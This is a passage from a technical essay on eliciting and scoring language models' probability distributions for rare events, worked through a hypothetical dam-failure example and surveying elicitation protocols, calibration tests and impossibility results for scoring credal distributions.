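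*Estimating Rare Events* also introduces a loss that penalises a tenfold error about equally whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. A tester can adjust it to penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The paper used this loss to compare methods for estimating how often small language models produce a given token. The most accurate method usually did best when the penalties were about equal, but a method that tended to overestimate did best when the loss penalised underestimates more. But the loss compares an estimate with the true rate, so a tester can use it only where that rate is known.

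Giving extra weight to extreme events doesn't help when the sample contains none. Lerch and colleagues studied forecasts of quantities, such as the height of a flood, using scores that give extra weight to high levels while remaining proper. Under these scores, the good forecaster again beat the exaggerator. In further simulations, however, they were often no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better forecast. When the chosen level was higher than every value in the sample, the forecast that gave less probability to extreme values got the better score, even if extreme values were more likely than it implied. The same bias favours a forecast of 1 in a million in a test where no dam fails.

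*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scores for forecasts of quantities can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in how forecasts treat the most extreme outcomes. For example, someone could take a correct forecast of flood heights and mix in a one-in-a-billion share of a distribution with far more extreme floods. The expected score would hardly change, but the added share would account for nearly all the predicted risk at great enough heights. A strictly proper score still gives the correct forecast the best expected score, but the margin over the altered forecast can be arbitrarily small.

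### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extend this result to whole classes of scoring rules and propose a separate check for extreme outcomes. The first part of the check compares how often floods exceed a high level with the forecast frequency. The second part tests whether the forecasts correctly described the sizes of the floods that exceeded that level. A forecast can be calibrated overall and still fail this check.

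For a yes-or-no question such as whether a dam will fail, only the first part applies. The tester divides the number of failures by the sum of the stated probabilities. In a test on 100,000 independent dams, the model's probabilities would add up to 100, but only about 10 dams would fail. The ratio of 0.1 makes the tenfold error obvious, whereas the calibration error would still be only about 0.0009. With 3,000 dams, the ratio would usually be zero, so the tester would learn little about the size of the error.

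Forecasts can also have a good ratio and still be useless individually. Tichy points out that randomly shuffling forecasts among the items doesn't change their average. A model could therefore assign the highest probabilities to the safest dams and still pass, so a tester also needs a proper score.

Developers can also add a penalty for poor tail calibration during training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this for forecasts of UK wind speed in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. Using more flexible models alone didn't fix the forecasts of extreme winds. Adding the penalty improved them but made the forecasts less well calibrated overall. If language models behave similarly, improving their forecasts of disasters may make their forecasts of everyday events somewhat worse.

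## How can a full credal distribution be drawn out of a model?

A dam operator deciding whether to pay for a survey needs the distribution behind the model's number. Risk analysts have long elicited such distributions from engineers, ecologists and military officers, and most of their procedures are easy to turn into prompts. But the analysts designed them for quantities such as distances and populations, and several work for rare events only with a different scale or question.

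### Quantiles and chips

An analyst can ask for quantiles, which are values that the forecaster thinks the unknown quantity has a given probability of falling below. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains how to do this with SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. The expert gives a feasible range, then a median that splits it into two equally likely parts, then a lower and an upper quartile that split those parts in the same way. To check the answers, the facilitator asks whether the expert would be equally happy to bet £10 on any of the four intervals. Software fits a curve to the answers, and the expert can revise them after seeing the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles.

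Dstl advises against asking people for a mean. In one experiment, people who looked at samples from a highly skewed population estimated the median and mode reasonably well but put the mean too close to the median. Analysts therefore ask for quantiles and calculate the mean from those. For a rare event, though, the mean depends mostly on the upper tail, and in other experiments people struggled to judge extreme tails. We don't know whether language models have the same weakness.

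In the running example, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all 1 in a million, so a curve fitted to them alone would put the mean there too and miss the hidden flaw. The prompt also has to ask for the 95th and 99th percentiles, which are both 1 in 1,000. Answers in the form "1 in N" avoid long strings of zeros. The prompt should also define the median. Dstl suggests asking for the "most likely" value instead, to avoid confusing the expert. Using the most likely value does little harm when a belief is symmetric, but in the earlier lognormal example it differed from the median by a factor of about seven.

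In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the range into ten equal bins and the expert distributes 10 to 20 chips among them, each representing an equal share of credence. Equal bins don't work for rare events, because if the range runs from 0 to 1 in 1,000, every chance below 1 in 10,000 falls into the first bin. With one bin per order of magnitude, a forecaster with ten chips could put nine around 1 in a million and one around 1 in 1,000, as in the running example. The analyst should then calculate the mean directly from the chips, because a fitted curve with a single peak would spread credence over the gap between the two hypotheses.

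A model that spreads twenty chips across the bins can't express a credence between 0 and 5%. Credences that small can matter, since a 1% credence in an advanced flaw raised the mean elevenfold in an earlier example. The model can instead write a percentage for each bin, including fractions of a percent.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared quantiles with bin probabilities in a study of 1,147 people. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins, so quantiles better identified consistently good forecasters. But some people gave quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 25th percentile above the median. A tester can check a model's answers for this mistake automatically.

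### The four-step question

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe a procedure that requires less statistical knowledge in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in their range. The bounds come first so that experts consider extreme values before giving a best guess. Kauk's prompt used the opposite order.

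Analysts then stretch or shrink each range to a common confidence level. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* the bounds, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, the new bounds are

$$B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Stretching a range to a higher confidence level can fail for rare events. Suppose a model gives a best guess of 1 in 10,000 and is 60% confident that the chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Stretching that range to 90% confidence makes the lower bound negative, and the protocol would then cut it off at zero. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities gives a range from about 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 320.

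Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question when they ask for the probability of a single event, because experts find it difficult to state a probability about a probability. That leaves a range with no weight attached, which is closer to a credal set than to a credal distribution. A tester who wants a distribution has to keep the question and define "the truth" for it. For the dam, the truth could be the chance the model would state after learning the results of a full inspection. The protocol also doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, so the prompt has to.

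### Comparison with known odds

A forecaster can also choose between bets instead of naming a number. The tester offers two tickets for the same prize. One pays if the dam fails this year, and the other pays if someone draws the single marked ball from an urn of *N* balls. Suppose the forecaster prefers the urn ticket when *N* is 1,000 and the dam ticket when *N* is 1 million. Its probability that the dam fails lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If each choice of *N* halves the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, five more choices narrow the range to a factor of about 1.2.

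A bet on the failure itself gives only the mean. To find the spread, the tester can use a ticket that pays if an inspection puts the dam's chance of failing above 1 in 10,000. If the forecaster finds that ticket exactly as attractive as one that pays the same amount for drawing a marked ball from an urn with 10 marked balls out of 100, they have 10% credence that the chance is above that level.

People seem to give better ranges when they make comparisons than when they name values. Across four experiments, *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compared a procedure based on relative judgements with eight in which people estimated values directly. The relative procedure greatly reduced overconfidence in the ranges and produced more accurate best guesses.

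Familiar rare events, such as death by lightning, can serve the same purpose as urns. In experiments with people, such comparisons reduced large overestimates of rare risks, but the answers still depended heavily on whether the scale was "1 in X" or "X in 100,000". Answers may also shift towards the listed examples, as the public survey on extinction suggested. A tester should therefore choose reference events from every order of magnitude and check whether a different list changes the answer.

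### Splitting the event into steps

Forecasters may find it easier to judge several moderate probabilities than one tiny one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Estimators give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. A computer fits distributions to these estimates, then repeatedly draws a random value from each and combines the values to build a distribution for the whole risk. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts.

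Suppose a breach of the dam requires an extreme flood (a 1 in 100 chance this year), a jammed gate during the flood (1 in 10) and erosion that the dam can't withstand (1 in 10). Each figure is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way. If the three uncertainties are independent, the chance of a breach has a median of 1 in 10,000, a 90% interval from about 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 1,500, and a mean of about 1 in 5,100.

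But the uncertainties may share a cause. If the operator has neglected maintenance, both the gate and the dam wall may be worse than expected. If all three uncertainties were perfectly correlated, the median would stay the same but the mean would be nearly four times as high. A program that draws each value independently would miss this. For such cases, SHELF has a template in which experts estimate one quantity for each possible value of another.

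A list of steps also covers only the failures that someone thought of. This dam could fail on a dry day because of its hidden flaw, so the model should give a separate probability for failures that don't follow the listed steps.

### From three quantiles to a mean

Suppose a model puts the dam's chance of failing at a median of 1 in 10,000, with quartiles of 1 in 30,000 and 3 in 10,000. Each quartile is a factor of 3 from the median, so a lognormal fits all three numbers exactly. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations from its center, which gives

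$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 3}{0.674} \approx 1.63, \qquad \text{mean} = 0.0001 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 0.00038$$

The mean is therefore about 1 in 2,700. But three quantiles don't determine the tail, and other curves fit them almost as well. The table also includes a beta distribution and a log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom, which resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails. Dstl lists both for SHELF.

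| Assumed curve | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 690 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Log-Student-t, cut off at a chance of 1 in 10 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Log-Student-t, cut off at a chance of 1 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 420 |

The beta curve matches the median and upper quartile, but its lower quartile is 1 in 47,000. The other curves match all three quantiles exactly or very nearly, yet their means differ by a factor of six.

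Showing the forecaster the 95th percentile, as the SHELF procedure does, would not settle which curve is right, because that percentile differs by less than a factor of two between the lognormal and the heaviest-tailed curve. The curves differ mostly beyond that point. The top 5% of credence supplies about half of the mean under the lognormal and about nine tenths under the log-Student-t with a cutoff at 1.

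A log-Student-t distribution has no finite mean unless it is cut off. Dstl fits one in an example and gives its mean as 160.77 units, but that is the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the median. This mistake would matter little for a narrow lognormal, but for the dam it would give a mean of 1 in 10,000 regardless of the tail's shape.

It is safer to ask the model what could put the chance in the tail of the distribution. In SHELF's extension method, the expert gives probabilities for a second variable, then a distribution for the main quantity under each value of that variable. The combined distribution can have several peaks. For the dam, the model would state a 10% credence in the hidden flaw, then the chance of failure with and without it, which reproduces the running example. An engineer can dispute those numbers more easily than the choice of a curve.

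### Prompted intervals and token probabilities

Asking a model directly for an interval or a standard deviation is simpler, but the answer may describe the wrong kind of uncertainty. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, for each of 2,096 pairs of real variables. When they asked for a mean and a standard deviation, the model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time.

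The model gave the same standard deviation for 46 of 50 pairs of variables whose names were random strings, which carried no information about the variables. Its follow-up responses all gave an assumed sample size of 100. At that size, the measured correlation between unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 0.1. So the model's standard deviation reflected random variation between samples rather than ignorance about the variables. A prompt about the dam should likewise specify that the interval is for the chance of failure, not the variation in failures from year to year.

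Gong and Castro Fernandez also built distributions from token probabilities. GPT-4o wrote each correlation as a number, and they used the probabilities of the alternative tokens at each position to calculate how likely the model was to write other numbers. They smoothed the distribution by replacing each number with a small bell curve. When they set the width of these curves by a standard rule, the 95% intervals contained the true correlation 59.9% of the time. When they instead chose a much larger width using 300 other correlations with known values, coverage rose to 89.2%.

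Much of the final spread therefore came from the model's past errors rather than its token probabilities. This correction makes sense when the true values are known, but nobody can observe the true chance that a dam will fail. A tester could choose the smoothing width using lotteries and components with long service records, though the result might not carry over to dams. For rare events, the smoothing would also need a logarithmic scale. Otherwise, a curve wide enough for chances near 1 in 100 would erase the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

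### Variation between answers and between models

Researchers can also collect many answers and treat their spread as a distribution. What that spread measures depends on what changed between the answers.

| What changes | What the spread measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the random choice of tokens | Randomness in sampling, at the chosen settings |
| The wording of the question | Sensitivity to wording |
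| The persona, such as an engineer or an insurer | Differences between the people the model imitates |
| The fine-tuned copy of the model | Sensitivity to training choices |

None of these necessarily matches a belief about the dam's chance of failing. A model that miscalculated a lottery's odds in one run out of five would give varying answers, even though the lottery's rules fix the odds. A model can also give the same answer every time when that answer is an average of very different chances.

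The settings that control how a model chooses tokens can alone account for much of the variation in its answers. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, had four models write 100,000 stories using five methods of choosing tokens. Depending on the model, the choice of method accounted for 39.4% to 72.0% of what they classed as epistemic uncertainty. The study tested stories rather than forecasts, but a user asking how likely a dam is to fail can change the same settings without changing the model's evidence.

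Repeated answers can still help reduce noise. Dai and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. Repeated answers can also reveal hypotheses the tester hadn't considered. If one run in fifty gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000 based on a possible flaw in the foundation, the tester can add that hypothesis to the prompt and ask for a credence in it, rather than treating the 1 in 50 frequency as the credence.

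IDEA's discussion stage works in a similar way. Hemming and colleagues describe experts who estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. Their first average was 10.16, although all but one of them had answered 0.5 or less. After they discussed their reasons and answered again, the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

Several predictions can also define a credal set. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a model on the same data with different settings. For each possible answer, they took the lowest and highest probability that any version gave it. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in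 89% to 98% of those cases.

That rule doesn't help with the dam. If the versions put the probability of failure between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the model will always commit to "no failure", which the operator already expects. The bounds are more informative, but without weights they don't determine a mean. Adding more versions can only widen the bounds, yet they can still be too narrow because every version might leave out the same flaw.

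*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes a test for such intervals, in which the number of events should lie between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. A model that always answers "between 0 and 1" passes every time, but a reasonable model can fail when events are rare. For 3,000 dams with the interval above, the sums are 0.003 and 3, so a year without failures falls below the lower sum and the model fails the test, even if every dam is sound.

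### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai and colleagues train a second model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, to supply the distribution. This 1-billion-parameter language model reads a question and another model's point forecast, then produces a weighted mixture of five beta distributions over the event's chance. The mixture's mean becomes the new forecast, and its variance serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Since the calibrator needs only the text of the original forecast, it also works with models whose internals are not public.

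The model was trained on 7,824 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Part of the training rewards a good logarithmic score for the mixture's mean. One yes-or-no outcome per question can't determine the mixture's spread, so the rest of the training rewards a close match between the mixture and a histogram of human forecasts. The table gives the results on 1,614 later questions.

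| Original forecaster | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 → 0.125 | 0.104 → 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 → 0.135 | 0.119 → 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 → 0.133 | 0.111 → 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 → 0.137 | 0.164 → 0.050 |

The point forecasts improved, but some of the gain may come from learning how often events on these sites happen. The answer to 83% of the test questions was no, so a forecast of 17% for every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.141, better than any of the original models did. The human crowd scored 0.061. On questions from a third site, Kalshi, the calibrator still improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228, while two simpler recalibration methods made it worse.

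The evidence about the spread is weaker. Questions with a larger variance tended to have larger forecasting errors, and the variance predicted those errors more reliably than the models' stated confidence did. But the variance of a beta distribution with mean *m* is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*), which is also the expected Brier penalty of a perfectly calibrated forecast. Both are largest at 50%, so they would tend to rise together even if the calibrator had learned nothing about how much is unknown.

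The spread of human opinion also differs from the original model's own uncertainty. Dai and colleagues say that the calibrator has no access to that model's internal confidence. It predicts how much people will disagree, and people can agree on a number while being very unsure of the chance behind it. If every forecaster held the beliefs in the running example and reported the mean, the histogram would have a single spike at 1 in 9,900. For Polymarket, the histogram shows prices over a period of time rather than disagreement between people, so a price that fell from 40% to 5% after some news would look like a wide spread of opinion.

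Dai and colleagues simulated human forecasts on made-up questions, and a small neural network recovered the spread much better with those forecasts than without them. But they drew the forecasts from the true distribution of the chance, and real people's forecasts may not follow that distribution.

The method would also need changes to handle rare events. Its histograms of human forecasts have 100 bins, so every forecast below 1% falls into the lowest one, including both chances in the running example. To avoid extreme predictions, the calibrator requires both parameters of each beta distribution to exceed 1, which rules out the beta curve in the worked example because one of its parameters is about 0.48. Logarithmic bins would separate the forecasts below 1%, but this would be useful only if people on forecasting sites gave careful answers in that range.

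## Can a full credal distribution be scored?

An elicited distribution for the dam may look reasonable and still be wrong, so a tester needs some way to grade it. But the tester will observe only whether the dam fails. No scoring rule can use that outcome to reward the right spread, though a suitable one can reward the right mean.

### Why one outcome rewards only the mean

Suppose a forecaster reports a credal distribution *Q* and gets a penalty of *S*(*Q*, 1) if the event happens and *S*(*Q*, 0) if it doesn't. The formula *S* can be anything that gives finite penalties. If the event's chance is θ, the expected penalty is

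$$\theta\,S(Q,1) + (1-\theta)\,S(Q,0)$$

The forecaster doesn't know θ, so they average this expression over their actual credal distribution. Neither penalty depends on θ, so the averaging just replaces θ with its mean, *m*:

$$m\,S(Q,1) + (1-m)\,S(Q,0)$$

The expected penalty for a given report depends on the mean of the forecaster's beliefs but not on their spread. If two forecasters' beliefs have the same mean but different spreads, the same report is therefore best for both. Honesty would require them to give different reports, so no score can make it the single best policy for both.

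For example, someone who starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely has the belief Beta(3, 2) after seeing two heads in three tosses. A second person who starts the same way but sees 29 heads in 48 tosses has the belief Beta(30, 20). Both distributions have a mean of 60%, but the first has a 90% interval from about 25% to 90% and the second from about 48% to 71%. If a score on the next toss makes Beta(3, 2) the best report for the first person, it also makes Beta(3, 2) the best report for the second.

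Developers have nonetheless trained neural networks to output distributions over chances from one outcome per case. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common training penalty, which averages an ordinary penalty over the reported distribution. With the Brier score, a report with mean *r* and variance *v* receives a penalty of (*r* − *y*)² + *v*. For either of the two people above, the expected penalty is 0.280 for reporting Beta(3, 2), 0.245 for Beta(30, 20), and 0.240 for claiming to know that the chance is exactly 60%. Forecasters therefore minimise their expected penalty by claiming certainty they lack, however few tosses they have seen. Some developers add a term that penalises narrow distributions, but then the reported spread depends on how heavily they weight that term.

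Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other penalty could work. Their theorem says that no penalty is proper if it meets either of two conditions:

- The penalty varies almost continuously with the report, and for each outcome a report gets a lower penalty exactly when its mean gives that outcome a higher probability.
- Some report gets a lower penalty than another for an outcome to which it gives a lower mean probability, and an inequality also holds between the two reports' penalties for the other outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to one report beating another whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who honestly held the losing distribution would do better to report the winning one.

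They note that the two conditions are "not entirely exhaustive".

The first half of the theorem is too strong as stated. The Brier score of the reported mean meets the first condition and is proper, because no report has a lower expected penalty than an honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because every other distribution with the same mean has the same expected penalty. The averaging argument above proves the weaker conclusion that no penalty is strictly proper, without using either condition.

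Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to scoring a distribution over chances when the tester observes only outcomes. They conclude that a learner can't get its uncertainty about a chance from outcomes alone and needs a prior. Dai and colleagues' calibrator avoided the problem by learning the spread of its distribution from human forecasts.

Single outcomes can still expose some bad spreads. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes grouping cases that received the same distribution and comparing how often the event occurred with that distribution's mean. Suppose a model gives many dams a mean of 1 in 10,000, some with a wide spread and some with a narrow one. If the dams with wide spreads fail twice as often as the others, the test will detect that the means are wrong. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, its spreads add no information about the outcome beyond what the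 means provide.

But a model can pass with the wrong spreads. If it reported Beta(30, 20) for every coin in a collection whose biases actually follow Beta(3, 2), 60% of the tosses would land heads, matching the reported mean. Hoarau also states the criterion in terms of variance, requiring the reported variance to equal the average squared distance between the reported chances and the observed frequency. This version doesn't test the spread either, because the two quantities are equal whenever the mean is right.

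### Ranges without weights

A credal set is even harder to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) calls a score proper for sets if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. This is demanding because the forecaster has no weights on those probabilities, so a gain under one can't offset a loss under another. The paper proves that no strictly proper score exists in this setting, and that a proper one must give every report the same score.

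For a yes-or-no event, the reason can be seen by comparing the reports "exactly 60%" and "anywhere from 0% to 100%". The expected penalty for each is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability. Someone who considers every probability admissible must never expect a larger penalty from the wide report, so its line can't rise above the line for "exactly 60%" anywhere. Someone who considers only 60% admissible must not expect a larger penalty from "exactly 60%", so the lines must meet at 60%. Two straight lines that meet between 0% and 100% without crossing are the same line, so the two reports get the same penalty whether or not the event happens. The same argument works if "exactly 60%" is replaced by any set that contains a probability other than 0 or 1.

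Singh and colleagues cite similar impossibility results from 2012, 2015 and 2017, and say the 2015 paper showed how scores for sets can reward false precision.

If the forecaster knows how the decision-maker will combine the admissible probabilities, they can combine the expected scores for each report in the same way and so compare any two reports. Singh and colleagues pay the forecaster a share of the decision-maker's gains, and prove that under this rule no report scores better than an honest one.

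Other reports often score equally well, though. If the dam operator averages the two ends of a range, "1 in a million to 1 in 1,000" leads to the same decision as "exactly 1 in 2,000", and so to the same payment. If the operator assumes the worst, the lower end doesn't affect the decision. Singh and colleagues show that a tie of this kind exists under any rule that prefers one action to another whenever it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set.

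They remove the ties by having the decision-maker choose the rule at random after receiving the report. Suppose the operator draws a weight between 0 and 1 for the upper end of the range, gives the rest to the lower end, and scores the resulting probability with the Brier score. The forecaster knows only that all weights are equally likely. If the reported upper end is off by *a* and the lower end by *b*, the expected extra penalty is

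$$\frac{a^2 + ab + b^2}{3}$$

which is zero only when both ends are honest. In effect, the forecaster makes one ordinary forecast for every possible weight, and the draw decides which one counts.

This requires a forecaster who is willing to judge their prospects by the randomly drawn weights, and someone who rejects weights on principle may be unwilling to. The incentive is also tiny for rare events. Reporting a lower end of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million would add about 3 in 100 billion to the expected Brier penalty, so a tester would need a score more sensitive near zero.

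### Two outcomes with one unknown chance

A second outcome helps score a credal distribution if it has the same unknown chance as the first. For example, if two dams of the same design share an unknown chance of failing, the probability that both fail is the average of the squared chance. This equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so it differs between beliefs with the same mean but different variances.

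| | Beta(3, 2) | Beta(30, 20) | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one event | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Probability of both events | 0.400 | 0.365 | 1 in 10 million |
| Probability of both if the chance were known to equal the mean | 0.360 | 0.360 | 1 in 98 million |
| Probability of the second event after the first happens | 0.667 | 0.608 | 1 in 1,009 |
| Standard deviation of the chance | 0.20 | 0.07 | 3 in 10,000 |

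A tester can therefore ask for the probability of one event and the probability that both events happen, and grade each answer with a strictly proper score. The variance of the credal distribution is the second answer minus the square of the first.

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, give a penalty that needs only one reported number, *r*:

$$\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 - y_2)^2\right)^2$$

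The best report is the variance a single toss would have if the bias were known, averaged over the distribution of possible biases. This is 0.200 under Beta(3, 2) and 0.235 under Beta(30, 20). Both distributions give a 60% probability of heads, so the total variance of a toss is 0.24 in each case. The remainder, 0.040 under Beta(3, 2) and 0.005 under Beta(30, 20), comes from not knowing the bias.

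*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) works out which features of a belief distribution can be honestly elicited with a given amount of data. In its example, a regulator asks a drug company what share of patients a new drug helps, and can test the drug on a few patients itself. With one patient, the regulator can reward the company for honestly reporting the mean of its distribution over that share. With two, it can also reward an honest report of the variance. No finite number of patients is enough to do the same for the median or mode.

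A developer who trains a model only on outcomes can reward it for reporting its mean chance, but not its median. Someone with 89.8% credence that the chance is exactly zero and 10.2% that it is 1 in 1,009 has the same mean and variance as the forecaster in the running example. The two therefore assign the same probabilities to every result for a pair of dams, although their medians are zero and 1 in a million respectively. A third dam would distinguish these two beliefs, but other pairs with different medians would still give identical probabilities.

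(Statisticians often say that a score can elicit a median, and Casalaina-Martin and colleagues list it among the quantities that one can. They mean the median of something the tester observes, such as the height of a flood. Nobody observes the dam's chance of failing.)

Rare events need far more pairs than coins do. If a forecaster reports a credal distribution of Beta(3, 2) and the coins' biases really follow it, about 250 pairs of tosses would typically favour that report over Beta(30, 20) by a factor of 15. In the running example, it would take about 20 million pairs of dams to favour the correct spread over no spread by the same factor, because almost all the evidence comes from pairs in which both dams fail.

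Average errors also hide the problem. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) add the average gap between the reported and actual mean to the average gap between the reported and actual mean of the squared chance. For a model with a little random noise added to its outputs, they can estimate this total from *n* pairs to within roughly 1/√*n*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do much better in general. With a million pairs, that is about 0.001. A forecaster who reported the right mean for the dams but no spread would have a total error of 0.00000009, far below that margin.

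### Training on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat*, by Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), turns paired outcomes into a way of training models. The training data contain two independent answers to each question, and the model learns to predict the first answer alone and then the second with the first in view. A student who knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper. In the same way, a model that already knows the chance of each answer should not change its prediction after seeing one. The variance of the chance is

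$$P(\text{first}) \times \left[P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) - P(\text{first})\right]$$

For the dam, this is 0.0001009 × (0.000991 − 0.0001009), or about 0.00000009. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its means and variances for the unknown chance are calibrated.

A tester could ask a language model the same two questions: how likely is this dam to fail, and how likely would it be to fail if another dam of the same design had just failed? The answers would give the variance that the model's forecasts imply, so the tester wouldn't have to ask the model to describe a distribution. Only data on real pairs can show whether that variance is right.

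Johnson and colleagues tested the method on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The last two columns of the table should match.

| Method and task | Average predicted variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair-trained network, original photographs | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Eight separately trained networks, original photographs | 0.014 | 0.053 |
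| Best pair-trained network, harder version | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Eight separately trained networks, harder version | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The eight networks did not disagree more on the harder task, although their errors nearly tripled. Variation between copies of a language model may likewise fail to reflect its uncertainty about a dam.

Text was harder. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of pi. They then divided the probability of each answer by its probability after the model had seen that same answer. For a calibrated model this ratio can't exceed 1, but for their model it sometimes reached 10,000 or more, usually when the first answer was malformed.

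The method also gives an interval for the chance, but a variance captures little of the shape of a skewed belief. In the running example, the 95% interval extends from zero to about 1 in 700 and contains both hypotheses.

The two outcomes have to be independent once the chance is fixed. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extended the method to numerical measurements, such as those from wind tunnels, where researchers can repeat an experiment. They proved that entering the same measurement twice recovers only the total uncertainty. If one coin toss is counted twice, for example, "both" tosses land heads 60% of the time under either Beta distribution, so the formula gives each distribution a variance of 0.24.

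### More than two outcomes per case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of outcomes. In the paper's example, a model looks at X-rays and gives some patients a 50% probability of needing a cast. Either all of these patients' scans are ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, and the model can't tell which are which. One doctor's opinion per scan gives a 50–50 split in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

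A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases for which it reports a given distribution, the true chances follow that distribution. Nobody can check this directly, but with *k* outcomes per case a tester can check the distribution's first *k* moments, which are the averages of the chance, its square, and so on up to its *k*th power. Ahdritz and colleagues also prove that if a model perfectly predicts the pattern of *k* yes-or-no outcomes, its distribution is close to the true one. Turning one distribution into the other would require moving the chances by at most 1/(2√*k*) on average.

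That is useful for X-rays, where 100 opinions per scan guarantee an average error of at most five percentage points. For the dam, even a million outcomes would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.0005, about five times the mean. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual error could be much smaller.

What the repeated labels measure also matters. Several doctors' opinions about a scan show what share of doctors would recommend a cast, and yes-or-no answers from 100 engineers would likewise measure their opinions, not the dam's chance of failing. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to outcomes that happen only once, such as what becomes of a particular patient.

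### Scoring quantiles against a rate measured later

The obstacle disappears if the tester eventually learns the chance itself. Azrieli and colleagues point out that if a regulator could observe the true share of patients a drug helps, it could use classical scores, such as Matheson and Winkler's from 1976, to reward the company for reporting its whole distribution.

One way to do this is to score quantiles. Let *q* be the reported quantile at level τ, such as 0.95 for the 95th percentile, and let *x* be the rate measured later. The penalty is

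$$\begin{cases} \tau\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

When a forecaster reports a 95th percentile, the penalty is 19 times as large if the rate is above the reported value as it is if the rate is the same distance below. The forecaster does best by reporting a value they think the rate has a 95% chance of not exceeding.

For rare events, a tester should apply the formula to the logarithms of *q* and *x*. This doesn't change which report is best, but it makes the penalty sensitive to differences between small chances. In the running example, an honest 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000 has an expected penalty of 0.135, measured in powers of ten. Reporting 1 in a million would raise that to 0.285. A tester can score several quantiles this way and add the penalties. The tester can score the mean separately by its squared distance from the measured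 rate.

Components with long service records suit this method. Suppose a million valves of a new design share one unknown failure rate, and a forecaster's beliefs about it match the running example. About one valve will fail if the rate is 1 in a million, and about 1,000 will fail if it is 1 in 1,000, so the count will leave almost no doubt about which rate is true. A forecast of the count is better than a forecast of the rate, because a test with no failures gives a measured rate of zero, which has no logarithm.

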